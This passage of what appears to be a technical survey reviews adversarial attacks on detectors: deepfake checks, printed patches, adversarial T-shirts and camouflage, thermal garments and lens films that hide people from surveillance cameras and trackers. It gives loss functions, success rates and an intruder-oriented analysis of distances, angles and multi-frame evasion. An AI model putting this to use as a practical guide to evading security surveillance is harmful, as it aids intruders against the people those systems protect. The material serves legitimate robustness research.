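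*D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) studies a system that gives callers a task, then checks whether they performed it and whether the voice is fake. Audio altered to fool the task check did not transfer to the deepfake detectors. This is evidence that the system can resist an attacker who prepares for only one check. It is weaker evidence that the system can resist an attacker who knows about both checks and lowers the two scores together, as Eddoubi and colleagues did with several image detectors.

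A forger can alter a video's picture and soundtrack independently, so checking each separately doesn't create such a conflict. The forger does have to carry out a second attack and is less likely to succeed, but the platform gets more false alarms, as it does when it runs several image detectors.

A detector that compares speech with lip movements should be harder to attack, because a forger has to keep the two consistent. But it is still a neural network, and an attacker who has its parameters can use gradients to alter both the audio and the video. Neither Hussain and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues attacked a detector of this kind, so their results don't show how much harder the comparison makes an attack.

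A detector could also use several microphones, because a voice reaches each one at a slightly different time. *Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection using an Adaptive Learnable Beamformer* (2025) argues that an attacker can't easily counterfeit these spatial cues, but this is a reason it gives for the design, not the result of an attack. The defender must also control the microphones, so the method could protect a smart speaker but not a platform that receives a finished file.

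## How does a printed patch hide a person from a detector?

The simplest way to hide from a person detector is to carry an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that fills a small part of the picture. No perturbation budget limits how much the patch can change the pixels it covers, but the attacker can't alter anything outside it, so the face, arms, legs and background reach the detector unchanged.

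### Every overlapping box has to fail

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that hundreds or thousands of a detector's candidate boxes usually overlap the same person. Non-maximum suppression normally removes the duplicates, but if a patch defeats only the highest-scoring box, the detector can still find the person from one of the others.

Suppose three boxes fit a person well, with scores of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.45, and the alarm threshold is 0.4. Without an attack, the detector reports the 0.92 box and discards the other two as duplicates. If a patch cuts the top score to 0.10, the detector reports the 0.81 box instead, and the operator gets the same alarm with a slightly different outline. If the patch also suppresses the 0.81 box, the 0.45 box still triggers the alarm. To hide the person, a single patch has to bring all three scores below 0.4 at the same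 time, which means lowering them by more than 0.52, 0.41 and 0.05 respectively.

Hiding a person from a detector is harder than pushing one score below a threshold, but not thousands of times harder, because most candidate boxes already score close to zero. Neighbouring boxes also depend on much the same pixels, so a pattern that lowers one score tends to lower those around it.

### What the patch has to achieve

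Earlier physical attacks on detectors had used stop signs, which all look alike. Thys and colleagues wanted a pattern that worked on people, who differ in build, clothing and pose. They ran YOLOv2 over photographs from INRIA, a collection of mostly full-length pedestrians, and pasted a patch at the centre of every box it returned. Before pasting, they randomly rotated and rescaled the patch, changed its brightness and contrast, and added noise. This is expectation over transformation with a modest range of changes. They then ran the detector again, calculated a loss, and adjusted the patch's colours to reduce it.

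The loss has three terms:

$$L = \max_k o_k \;+\; \alpha \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} |p - c| \;+\; \beta \sum_{p \in P} \sqrt{h_p^2 + v_p^2}.$$

The term that hides the person is the maximum objectness, maxₖ oₖ, where oₖ is the objectness score of candidate box k. Minimising this maximum suppresses the reserve boxes in turn. If the scores in the example above were objectness scores, the optimiser would lower the score of the 0.92 box until it fell below 0.81, and then lower whichever score was highest.

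The middle term measures printability. P is the patch, C is a set of colours that a printer can reproduce, and the sum grows with the distance between each pixel p and the nearest printable colour. Without this term, the attack could depend on colours that the printer would replace. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) found that the patch was no stronger without the term, even though dropping it allows more colours. YOLOv2's AP was 44.60% with the patch made without the term, compared with 24.97% with the original patch. They tested only one patch of each kind, so the difference may be partly luck.

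The last term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels: hₚ is the difference between pixel p and the one beside it, and vₚ is the difference between p and the one below. The term favours smooth areas of colour over fine speckle, which a camera would blur at a distance. The weights α and β set how much printability and smoothness matter relative to hiding the person.

Later attacks change how the hiding term treats the reserve boxes. Wu and colleagues add up a penalty over all of them:

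$$\sum_i \max(s_i + 1,\, 0)^2.$$

Here sᵢ is a raw score, and a positive value means that the detector has found something. Only boxes that score above −1 contribute, so none of the patch's limited area goes to boxes that the detector would discard anyway. The highest-scoring boxes contribute most.

### Results on the INRIA photographs

Thys and colleagues made patches with three versions of the hiding term and compared them with a patch of random noise.

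| Patch | Recall at threshold 0.4 | AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% | 94.02% |
| Minimises the class score | 77.58% | 82.08% |
| Minimises objectness times class score | 39.31% | 42.8% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% | 25.53% |

The noise patch hides about 13% of people simply by covering part of the body. The class-score patch raises that share by only about 10 percentage points, while the objectness patch raises it by 61. Bagley and colleagues retested the objectness patch six years later and got almost the same AP.

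Thys and colleagues explain that minimising the objectness score worked better than minimising the class score because the latter tended to make the detector give the person a different label. One patch that minimised both scores came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. Relabelling is likely because YOLOv2's class scores for a box add up to 1, so a patch can lower the score for "person" only by raising the score for another class. To lower objectness, it only has to make the detector treat the area as background. A teddy-bear pattern should also transfer badly to a detector that has no teddy-bear class.

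This explains the relabelling better than the recall figures, since a person labelled as a teddy bear also sets off no alarm for people. The ranking also does not hold for every attack. Wu and colleagues' attack on one-stage detectors such as YOLOv2 suppresses a score that they describe as the strength of the "person" class. Their patch cut YOLOv2's AP from 63.6% to 10.7%, while a plain grey patch cut it only to 48.0%.

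The 26.46% figure also comes from digitally edited photographs rather than a field test. Software pasted the patches into the photographs in the same way as during optimisation. The test used YOLOv2's own boxes on the unaltered photographs as ground truth, so the top row of the table shows 100% and anyone the detector had already missed isn't counted. When the attack failed, the patch was usually off the person's centre.

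Thys and colleagues printed the patch, about 40 cm square, and filmed people holding it. They report that it seemed to work quite well when held in the right place, but they give no success rate. They also say that their patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each one.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of printing by taking 630 photographs at 15 locations, using printed posters and unpatterned controls. The optimised posters lowered detection more than the controls did, but less than the same patterns had in digital tests. To find out why, the team printed photographs of people, dressed them in paper patches and photographed these "paper dolls". The dolls evaded YOLOv2 only slightly more often than the posters, although they exactly reproduced the people in the digital images. The team therefore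 attributes most of the loss to the camera, which pixelates, compresses and processes the picture.

### Why a small square affects a whole-body box

The patch must be acting on particular features that the detector has learned. Covering part of a person can't be the main explanation, because the grey and noise patches cover just as much. The pattern's general look doesn't explain the effect either. When Wu and colleagues held their YOLOv2 poster upside down, which leaves its colours and size unchanged, it performed poorly. They also tried a crop from Georges Seurat's *A Sunday on La Grande Jatte* that resembles the optimised pattern to a human eye, but in digital tests it was not consistently better than plain grey.

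A printed patch can change the features a network calculates for other parts of an image, because each feature depends on a wide area called its receptive field. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) studied this in *PatchGuard*, using a ResNet-50 that classifies whole images. Each feature in its last layers depends on an area of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the picture the network normally receives. The team optimised patches that covered 3% of the image and calculated which class the network would have chosen from each spot alone. On a set of images with ten classes, the patches raised the share of spots with a wrong answer from 15.3% to 56.4%, and the network misclassified 99.1% of the images.

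More than four in ten spots still gave the right answer, but the patch outweighed them by producing extremely large values for the wrong class. The network averages over all the spots, so a few extreme values can overcome many moderate ones.

A detector doesn't average over the whole image, but it also calculates each box's score by adding up weighted evidence. Suppose that 20 parts of a body each add 0.2 to a total s, and that the score is

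$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

With the whole body visible, s is 4 and the score is 0.98. Covering three of the parts with blank cardboard reduces s to 3.4 and the score only to 0.97. If a pattern on the cardboard instead contributes −1.5 in each of the three places, s falls to −1.1 and the score to 0.25, below the threshold of 0.4, even though the other 17 parts are still visible and still add to s. A real detector is far more complicated, but the example shows how a pattern that supplies evidence against a person's presence can hide them when blank cardboard in the same places would not.

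Receptive fields may also explain why the patch's position matters. Xiang and colleagues note that a feature depends much more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges. A patch held too far to one side is still within the receptive field of the boxes that fit the person, but it influences them less.

Detectors also use the surroundings of an object, so an attacker can exploit them without covering the object. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put a patch covering less than 6% of the image in the top-left corner of photographs, where it touched no object of the class under attack. With a patch optimised for each photograph, YOLOv2's average AP over 20 classes fell from 76.0% to 55.4%. One reusable patch per class did about as well, while white or random patches in the same corner did not reduce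 accuracy. Retraining the detector to rely less on context weakened the attack, which is good evidence that context was the cause. A patch on the body can reduce AP by much more, so context is probably only part of the explanation for hidden people.

It is less clear whether a patch draws the network's response towards itself or weakens its response to the body. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined both possibilities in *AdvSerial* using Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. For one published clothing pattern, the map showed strong peaks on the pattern and a weaker response to the body. For the team's own pattern, the response was spread thinly over the scene and no longer followed the body's shape. The maps cover six images, so they illustrate both mechanisms but do not show how common each is.

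An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that some patches weaken features that many kinds of object share. A patch optimised only to hide buses cut the average precision for people from 83.3% to 16.0%, while a grey patch cut it to 35.8%.

### Do patches transfer to other detectors?

An intruder rarely knows which detector a camera system uses. Bagley and colleagues pasted the patch that Thys and colleagues had made for YOLOv2 into the INRIA test photographs, then ran seven other detectors on them. Five were versions of YOLOv5, from n (the smallest) to x (the largest). Another was DETR, a transformer.

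| Detector | AP with a random patch | AP with the YOLOv2 patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.23% | 24.97% | 67.26 |
| YOLOv5n | 91.89% | 34.55% | 57.34 |
| YOLOv5s | 93.75% | 33.25% | 60.50 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.69% | 74.14% | 22.55 |
| YOLOv5l | 86.45% | 75.29% | 11.16 |
| YOLOv5x | 88.40% | 80.65% | 7.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54% | 72.55% | 21.99 |
| DETR | 77.68% | 51.22% | 26.46 |

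The patch's effect depended more on the detector's size than on its model family. It worked almost as well on the two smallest versions of YOLOv5 as on YOLOv2, but hardly at all on the largest. DETR's score fell from 100% to 51% with the patch, but a random patch produced nearly half of that drop.

Wu and colleagues had found much better transfer to Faster R-CNN. Their YOLOv2 patch reduced the AP of one version from 82.2% to 21.5%, while a grey patch reduced it only to 50.0%. A patch made for another version of Faster R-CNN transferred less well to YOLOv3, leaving its AP at 57.6%, not much below the 65.6% with a grey patch. Their patches evidently covered more of the body, since even the grey one lowered AP so much. Wu and colleagues also optimised their patches on 10,000 varied photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, instead of the INRIA pedestrian images. This choice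 probably matters, because their YOLOv2 patch made from INRIA images also transferred less well when printed.

Newer detectors resist the 2019 patch even better. Huang and colleagues put it on computer-generated pedestrians seen from a raised camera. It hid 52.6% of them from YOLOv2, compared with 17.0% for plain white, but the small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 still found 92.0%, 96.7% and 95.4%. When the pedestrians wore the team's own pattern, which covers a whole garment, YOLOv8 found 64% of them and YOLOv10 found 67%, but YOLOv12 still found 92%.

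Newer designs are still vulnerable because an attacker can make a new patch for them. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds two terms to the usual loss for optimizing a patch. One pushes the predicted boxes away from the person's true position, and the other is meant to make high-scoring boxes eliminate one another during non-maximum suppression. Patches made for YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 reduced those detectors' average precision on the INRIA dataset to 7.4% and 7.0%, respectively.

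Yan and colleagues also report strong transfer among eight detectors, none of them a transformer. Every patch cut the AP of every other detector to below 45% on INRIA. The paper's text and table heading conflict on which detector in each pair is the victim, so the individual results are hard to use, but the 45% limit holds either way. Huang and colleagues found far less transfer for older patches, though with a different camera angle and attack. Yan and colleagues give no result for a plain or random patch of the same size, so part of the effect may come from the patch simply covering some of the person.

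### Are transformers harder to fool?

The results for transformer-based detectors conflict. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, made white-box patches for 11 detectors. With no defence, the AP for people averaged 30.7% and ranged from 4.6% for Deformable DETR, a transformer, to 65.1% for YOLOv7. But *DisPatch* (2025) reports that the original DETR held up better than YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN against three attacks on INRIA.

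The ranking by Zheng and colleagues may partly reflect their choice of attacks. They made 94 patches with 13 methods, but running every method on every detector would have produced 143, so the detectors did not all face the same mix. The mix matters because patches made with the method of Thys and colleagues left an average AP of 34%, while two methods designed to produce natural-looking patches left it above 70%.

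A detector that is vulnerable to patches made for it can still resist patches made for other detectors. In tests by Huang and colleagues, clothing patterns made for YOLO detectors succeeded only 16% to 62% of the time against Deformable DETR, while patterns made for Deformable DETR succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO detectors.

Query attacks offer another comparison between detector designs. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, used only the detector's scores to choose the position, pattern and size of a patch for each image. They attacked the highest-scoring object of any kind, and counted a success if its confidence fell by at least 0.25 and ended at 0.10 or less. The attack succeeded on 59.1% of images against YOLOS, a transformer, 77.5% against YOLOv5 and 89.7% against Faster R-CNN. The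 Faster R-CNN figure is doubtful because the paper lists a typical fall in confidence of only 0.075 for that detector, well short of the required 0.25. Because each patch is fitted to a finished image, the method is also of little use to an intruder, who has to print the pattern before the camera takes the picture.

Printing weakens transfer further. Among the detectors that Wu and colleagues tested with posters, a version of Faster R-CNN was the most robust. It lost only a little accuracy, although the same YOLOv2 pattern had worked well against it digitally. FCOS was the most vulnerable, even though the team had never used it to make a patch. Bagley and colleagues displayed their YOLOv2 patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures. They also tried the patches on other detectors, but left out those results because the patches transferred so poorly.

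## Does the hiding last when the person moves or the camera changes?

With the best patch by Thys and colleagues, YOLOv2 missed 74% of the people in edited photographs. The method worked less well on clothing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues printed a patch made the same way on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it (*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, 2019). YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of frames.

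Several things distort an adversarial pattern when it is printed on a shirt and worn. Cloth folds, so some of the pattern disappears into creases and the rest shifts. When the wearer turns, the camera captures only a strip of it. The printer changes the colours, and at a distance each camera pixel blends several of them into one. The camera also blurs and compresses the picture, and Bagley and colleagues note that the choice of camera alone can make a large difference. According to *VFACamou* (2026), most physical attacks target rigid objects and transfer poorly to people.

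Expectation over transformation can prepare a pattern for movement and camera changes, but only if the attacker can simulate them realistically. Much of the progress in adversarial clothing has come from better simulations.

### Modelling the folds in a T-shirt

Xu and colleagues measured how a shirt deforms. They printed a checkerboard on one, filmed people moving in it, and located the corners of the squares in each frame. A formula called a thin plate spline turns the movements of these corners into a smooth warp of the whole surface. For a point p = (u, v) on the cloth, the shift in each direction is

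$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1 u + a_2 v + \sum_i c_i\, U(\|p - p_i\|), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r .$$

The first three terms move, stretch or tilt the whole cloth. Each pᵢ is a checkerboard corner, and its term bends the cloth around that corner. The team fitted a and c to the filmed movements, then applied warps like these to the pattern while optimising it. They also printed 960 colour samples on a shirt and fitted a second formula to predict how each digital colour will come out.

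In digital tests, the pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 74% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 61%. On printed shirts, the rates were 57% and 47%. Without the fold model, the printed shirts' rates were 37% and 26%, so against YOLOv2 the fold model accounts for about half of the improvement over the flat patch. The detection threshold was 0.7, which makes all these rates higher than they would be at the 0.4 that Thys and colleagues used.

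The shirt worked well up to 4 metres away and within 20° of straight ahead. Its success fell sharply at 30°, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. The shirt hid a running person in 63% of frames but a sitting person in only 32%, because sitting covers more of the pattern. Busy surroundings mattered less. The success rate was 73% in an office and 54% at a crossroads.

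In digital tests, a pattern made for either Faster R-CNN or YOLOv2 fooled the other detector only 10% to 13% of the time. A pattern optimised against both hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in 47% of frames and from YOLOv2 in 53%.

### A texture that works wherever it is cut

A fold model doesn't help when most of the pattern is out of view. Hu, Huang and colleagues called this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022). Covering the garment with copies of a patch doesn't solve it, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies and perhaps no complete one. In their digital tests, the whole patch by Thys and colleagues lowered YOLOv2's AP to 35%, while random pieces from a sheet of repeated patches lowered it only to 83%.

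Their alternative, AdvTexture, is a texture from which any piece should work. In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\tau}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c,\,t}\big[f\big(x_{t(c(\tau))}\big)\big].$$

Here τ is the texture, c cuts out a random piece of it, and t applies random folds and changes in size and lighting. The program pastes the piece onto the people in photograph x, and f is the detector's confidence in its boxes.

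The team first trained a network to generate textures of any size with the same statistical properties everywhere. They then searched for the most effective repeating unit, treating its left edge as joined to its right and its top as joined to its bottom. A piece that runs off one side continues on the other, so the pattern repeats without breaks. Random pieces of the finished texture cut the AP to 36%, almost as low as the intact patch did.

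A tailor made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth, and three people wore them while turning slowly 2 metres from a camera. YOLOv2's AP was 36% on these clothes, compared with 99.5% on clothing with the single patch. The dress hid its wearer in 89% of images, the T-shirt in 77% and the skirt in 29%, averaged over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Clothing in random colours hid the wearer in 9%. The texture worked almost perfectly from the front and back but less well from the sides, where less cloth is visible.

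AdvTexture's measured success depends partly on the overlap limit used to decide whether a person was detected. Its testers counted a person as hidden if no box overlapped the correct one by more than 0.5, measured by intersection over union. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, repeated the digital attack on Faster R-CNN with other limits. The success rate was 99.98% at 0.5 but only 21.7% at 0.1. The detector often still drew a badly fitting box around the person, which would be enough to set off an alarm. A later test of AdvTexture on YOLOv3 gave similar rates at both limits, so the problem does not affect every detector.

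### Camouflage designed on a simulated body

AdvTexture is also conspicuous. The 2023 paper, which shares several authors with AdvTexture, describes AdvCaT, a pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage. Each colour has its own control points, and a spot on the cloth usually takes the colour of the nearest one. The probability that spot x gets colour k is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{-\|x-b_{kj}\|/\alpha}}{\sum_i \sum_j e^{-\|x-b_{ij}\|/\alpha}} ,$$

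where b_{kj} is the j-th control point of colour k and α sets how gradually one colour gives way to another. A strict nearest-point rule would give the optimiser no gradient to follow. With probabilities, moving a point slightly has a slight effect on the detector's score, so the optimiser can tell which way to move it.

The program puts the pattern on a 3D model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers and renders it from many angles, favouring angles where the detector still finds the person. Warping the printed sheet directly to simulate creases would put colours in the wrong place, because a garment is cut from flat pieces and two points that meet at a seam may be far apart on the sheet. The team therefore warped the pattern on a second map, where neighbouring points on the body stay close together, and transferred the result back.

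In digital tests, AdvCaT hid the person from Faster R-CNN in 99.4% of images, from YOLOv3 in 94.5% and from Deformable DETR in 88.8%, using a pattern made for each detector. In a physical test with three actors, the printed clothes hid them from Faster R-CNN 85.9% of the time, compared with 19.3% for a version designed without simulated creases and 0% for random camouflage. These rates use the stricter overlap limit of 0.1. Success stayed above 61.5% at distances under 4 metres. In a survey of 93 people, AdvCaT scored 4.9 out of 7 for naturalness, compared with 5.1 and 6.1 for two common textures.

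Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, published the latest of these designs in August 2026. They build the camouflage from small square tiles. The optimiser adjusts the shapes inside each tile and also chooses which tile goes in each cell of a grid, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{det}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{edge}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{seam}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{div}} .$$

L_det is the detector's "person" score. The edge term penalises neighbouring tiles whose shapes don't line up, the seam term penalises sudden colour changes between them, and the last term penalises using only a few tiles. Because each tile has its own adjustable shapes, the effect should depend less on the pattern as a whole, so a fold or an arm across the chest should weaken it less.

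AdvTiles has an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. This figure appears to be digital, since the tests on many detectors used rendered images. Against YOLOv5 alone, the digital rate was 97.5%, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT. However, older patterns did about as well when the team repeated them over the whole garment, with 96.9% for AdvTexture and 97.2% for AdvReal, an earlier design by Huang and colleagues. The main advance is therefore that a pattern this effective can now pass as camouflage. In the physical test, AdvTiles clothes succeeded more than 90% of the time at most angles around the wearer, while AdvCaT's success varied widely with the angle and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

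### Distance, walking and high cameras

Colours blend at a distance, which can erase fine detail that an attack depends on. As a remedy, Bagley and colleagues propose grouping the patch's pixels into small areas of uniform colour, called superpixels, and redrawing the groups throughout the optimisation. The best such patch cut YOLOv2's AP to 16%, compared with 25% for the original patch by Thys and colleagues. Grouping the pixels of a finished patch weakened it, leaving AP at 31%.

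In the team's tests with cardboard figures, at 2 to 9 metres and up to 45° to either side, the superpixel patches usually did better than the original, but every patch tended to become less effective with distance. The results also jumped suddenly, which the team attributes to factors such as lighting and losses in the camera. In a smaller trial with real people, the patches usually failed when the wearer moved or rotated them.

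Wang and colleagues' digital tests show the same decline for clothing. The table gives the share of images in which the detector missed the person.

| Pattern | 3 m | 4.5 m | 6 m | 7.5 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 16.8% | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| AdvTexture | 44.4% | 45.7% | 41.4% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| AdvCaT | 65.2% | 40.8% | 42.0% | 33.5% | 29.1% |
| AdvTiles | 95.9% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 60.8% |

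Random camouflage seems to improve with distance because smaller figures are harder to detect whatever they wear. At 9 metres, AdvCaT did no better than random camouflage. AdvTiles' advantage over random camouflage fell from 79 percentage points at 3 metres to 29 at 9 metres.

Huang and colleagues saw a different trend with a real surveillance camera and a person walking from 5 to 30 metres away. Their garment pattern, AdvSerial, mostly kept YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 scores below the detection threshold. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR still found the wearer fairly reliably at close range but did worse at medium and long range. A distant figure gives a detector less evidence of a person to outweigh the pattern, so distance can help the attacker as long as the pattern remains visible. Whether distance helps or hurts the attacker probably depends on how coarse the pattern is and which detector the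 operator uses.

Movement affects detection even at close range. In ten videos by Huang and colleagues, the smallest version of YOLOv5 found people in ordinary clothes in every frame. It found a person wearing AdvTexture in 8% of frames when they stood still and 53% when they walked. For AdvSerial, the figures were 9% and 36%. The team attributes this to moving limbs, which cover parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's shape. Running should have the same effect, but the detector found running people in only 16% of frames, so either the explanation is incomplete or ten videos are too few to test it.

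Researchers often test adversarial clothing at eye level, but security cameras usually look down. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested earlier designs in simulated videos from cameras 40° to 70° above the person. AdvCaT hid the wearer in 41% of frames overall and 21% at 40°, while AdvTexture did so in 81% and 67%. All the earlier designs worked better at steeper angles, perhaps because detectors are worse at recognising people from above. The comparison didn't include ordinary clothing, so we can't tell how much of the success was due to the patterns.

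The results also depend on the simulator. In Huang and colleagues' own renderings, AdvSerial succeeded almost every time at camera angles up to 60°. On a separate simulated benchmark with the camera at 60°, five versions of the pattern hid the person in only 29% to 46% of images on a sunny day, compared with 6% for ordinary clothing. At night they hid the person in 54% to 79% of images, but the detector also missed 31% of people in ordinary clothing. An attacker who tests a garment only in the simulator used to design it can easily overestimate how well it works.

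### What happens over 50 frames?

All these rates describe single frames, but an intruder has to stay hidden for the whole time they are in view. Suppose a garment works in 96% of frames. If every frame were an independent trial, the chance of staying hidden for 50 frames, or two seconds at 25 frames per second, would be

$$0.96^{50} \approx 0.13 .$$

Consecutive frames are not independent, though, because they show the same person in nearly the same pose, light and place. A pattern that works in one usually works in the next. Failures are also concentrated in particular conditions. In physical tests, AdvSerial hid people from YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 at most angles, but its success dropped close to zero from a few angles behind them. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) reports that a person's position and the light level also affect a detector's confidence,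 even without special clothing, which creates blind spots in a fixed camera's view.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that on four walks out of five the camera sees the garment's strong side, which works in 99.9% of frames, and on the fifth it sees a weak side, which works in 80.4%. The average is still 96%, but the chance of staying hidden for 50 frames is now

$$0.8 \times 0.999^{50} + 0.2 \times 0.804^{50} \approx 0.76 .$$

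The same clustering hurts an intruder on a long or winding route. Someone who has to turn the garment's weak side to the camera for even a second will probably be detected, however well the garment works from the front.

Zhou and colleagues measured both rates. Their outfit of shirt, trousers and hat hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in 94.7% of simulated frames, and throughout the whole video in 73.6% of cases. In 200 real clips, it hid the wearer in 86.2% of frames but for the whole clip in only 39.6%. (The 86.2% matches the AdvTiles average by coincidence, and unlike that figure it comes from real clothes.) If frames were independent, the number n that would give the whole-clip rate is

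$$n = \frac{\ln 0.396}{\ln 0.862} \approx 6.2 .$$

Each clip behaved like about six independent trials, although one second of video has around 25 frames. With 25 independent frames, the outfit would have hidden the person throughout only 2% of clips. The true share of fully hidden clips may be somewhat above 39.6%, because the published definition of a fully hidden clip is stricter than the one for a hidden frame.

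The outfit did this well partly because the team optimised it for whole sequences. Their loss adds up the detector's confidence L(xₜ) over the frames of a simulated walk, with a weight for each frame:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = \sum_t w_t\, L(x_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\gamma L(x_t)}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma L(x_k)}} .$$

The optimiser gives the most weight to frames in which the detector is most confident, because the wearer is most likely to be found there. Without this weighting, the share of frames in which the wearer was hidden in physical tests fell from 86.2% to 71.3%, and the share of clips in which the wearer was hidden throughout fell from 39.6% to 4.2%. Removing the hat had a similar effect, lowering the rates to 61.7% of frames and 12.5% of clips. A garment can therefore have a high average over frames but almost never hide its wearer for an entire clip.

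The alarm rule determines how many frames an intruder can be detected in before the alarm sounds. If a single detection triggers it, the outfit failed in up to 60% of the real clips. An operator who wants fewer false alarms might require detections in several consecutive frames. That would help the intruder a great deal if failures were independent from frame to frame, but it helps much less because a garment that stops working tends to stop for several frames in a row.

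### Trackers and extra cameras

Many surveillance systems add a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame and can follow a person through a short gap in detections. Huang and colleagues tested four trackers. The table compares ordinary clothing with AdvSerial, which the team optimised by penalising a detection more when it interrupted a longer run of frames in which the person was hidden.

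| Tracker | Failure rate, ordinary clothing | Failure rate, AdvSerial | Longest loss in frames, ordinary clothing | Longest loss in frames, AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.7% | 56.7% | 10 | 74 |
| ByteTrack | 8.5% | 89.5% | 8 | 47 |
| QDTrack | 14.6% | 29.2% | 13 | 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6 | 8 |

DeepSORT and ByteTrack depend on a detector's boxes, so they lose the person when the detector does. The 74-frame gap in tracking lasts about three seconds at 25 frames per second. In the team's separate test of YOLOv2 at a simulated crossing, the longest unbroken run of misses was only about 29 frames, and the median was about 11. The tracking gap may be longer because DeepSORT needs several detections in a row to start a new track, so a brief detection doesn't end the gap.

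The pattern had much less effect on QDTrack, which also compares a person's appearance across frames, and almost none on SiamRPN++. SiamRPN++ searches each frame for something that resembles an image of the target, without using a person detector. A person or another system has to supply that image first, so the tracker can't find an intruder whom nobody has noticed. It could still be valuable after a single successful detection. In most of Zhou and colleagues' real clips, the detector found the wearer at least once, and a tracker of this kind might then keep following them, though neither team tested that combination.

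A second camera gives the operator another chance at that first detection. If one camera missed the wearer throughout 39.6% of clips and a second failed independently at the same rate, both would miss them in about 16%. The actual figure depends on where the cameras are, because two cameras side by side record almost the same picture and tend to fail together. Cameras at right angles are more useful against a garment such as AdvTexture, which hides the wearer less well from the side, since one camera has a side view when the other faces the front. AdvTiles works from nearly every direction, so a second angle should help less.

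Huang and colleagues also attacked Sparse4D-v3, a driving system that combines several cameras on a car with information from earlier frames. It already missed 36% of pedestrians without an attack. AdvSerial raised this to 66%, while AdvReal had no effect. The team attributes this to the system filtering out patterns that work only intermittently, but the 2019 T-shirt pattern reached 65% even though nobody optimised it for long runs. The car's cameras point in different directions, so most pedestrians are in view of only one at a time. The result is therefore weak evidence about two fixed cameras that watch the same doorway.

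### Thermal cameras and film on the lens

The second camera can also be a thermal one, which records the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. A printed pattern has little effect on it unless the pattern also changes the cloth's temperature or how strongly the cloth radiates. The attacker has to make a pattern of warm and cool areas, either by adding heat or by blocking the body's own. *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs* (2021) adds heat with the bulbs. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022) extends the idea to garments that work from several angles. The optimisation is in principle the same as for a printed patch, except that the attacker chooses where to put hot or cold areas instead of choosing colours. Weather, body heat and movement can later change the pattern.

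A system that combines visible and thermal images is harder to fool, because one garment has to produce a misleading pattern in both. An attacker can minimise the detection scores for both images together, but a change that lowers one score may raise the other. Recent papers try different ways to avoid this conflict. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses colour to control both images, since dark cloth absorbs more heat from light than pale cloth does. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) keeps the visible and thermal patterns in separate areas. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) uses heat to activate the attack.

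An attacker with access to the camera doesn't need special clothing. In 2021, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, in *The Translucent Patch*, described a small transparent film with blurry coloured spots that sticks to the lens. The film mixes its own colour γ into each pixel according to its opacity α:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\gamma .$$

The optimiser adjusts the position, size, shape and colour of the spots to hide one class of object while leaving others detectable. The film stays in the same place in the picture, so folds and viewing angles don't matter, and one film affects every object of that class.

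The team tested it on stop signs, not people. They put the film on a webcam and pointed it at a screen showing driving videos. YOLOv5 missed 42% of the stop signs it had found without the film, compared with 21% when the spots were random. It also missed 22% of other objects, a class that included people, but with random spots it missed almost as many (19%). A plain red film hid 93% of the stop signs, but also 83% of everything else, which an operator would soon notice.

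In most scenes the detector eventually found the stop sign, but late, which is dangerous for a car that has to brake. A later detection is acceptable for a security camera, provided it comes before the intruder leaves the picture.

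## Can forensic classifiers be made to resist attack?

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images so that it learns to label them correctly. *Fragile Reconstruction* gives the standard formula:

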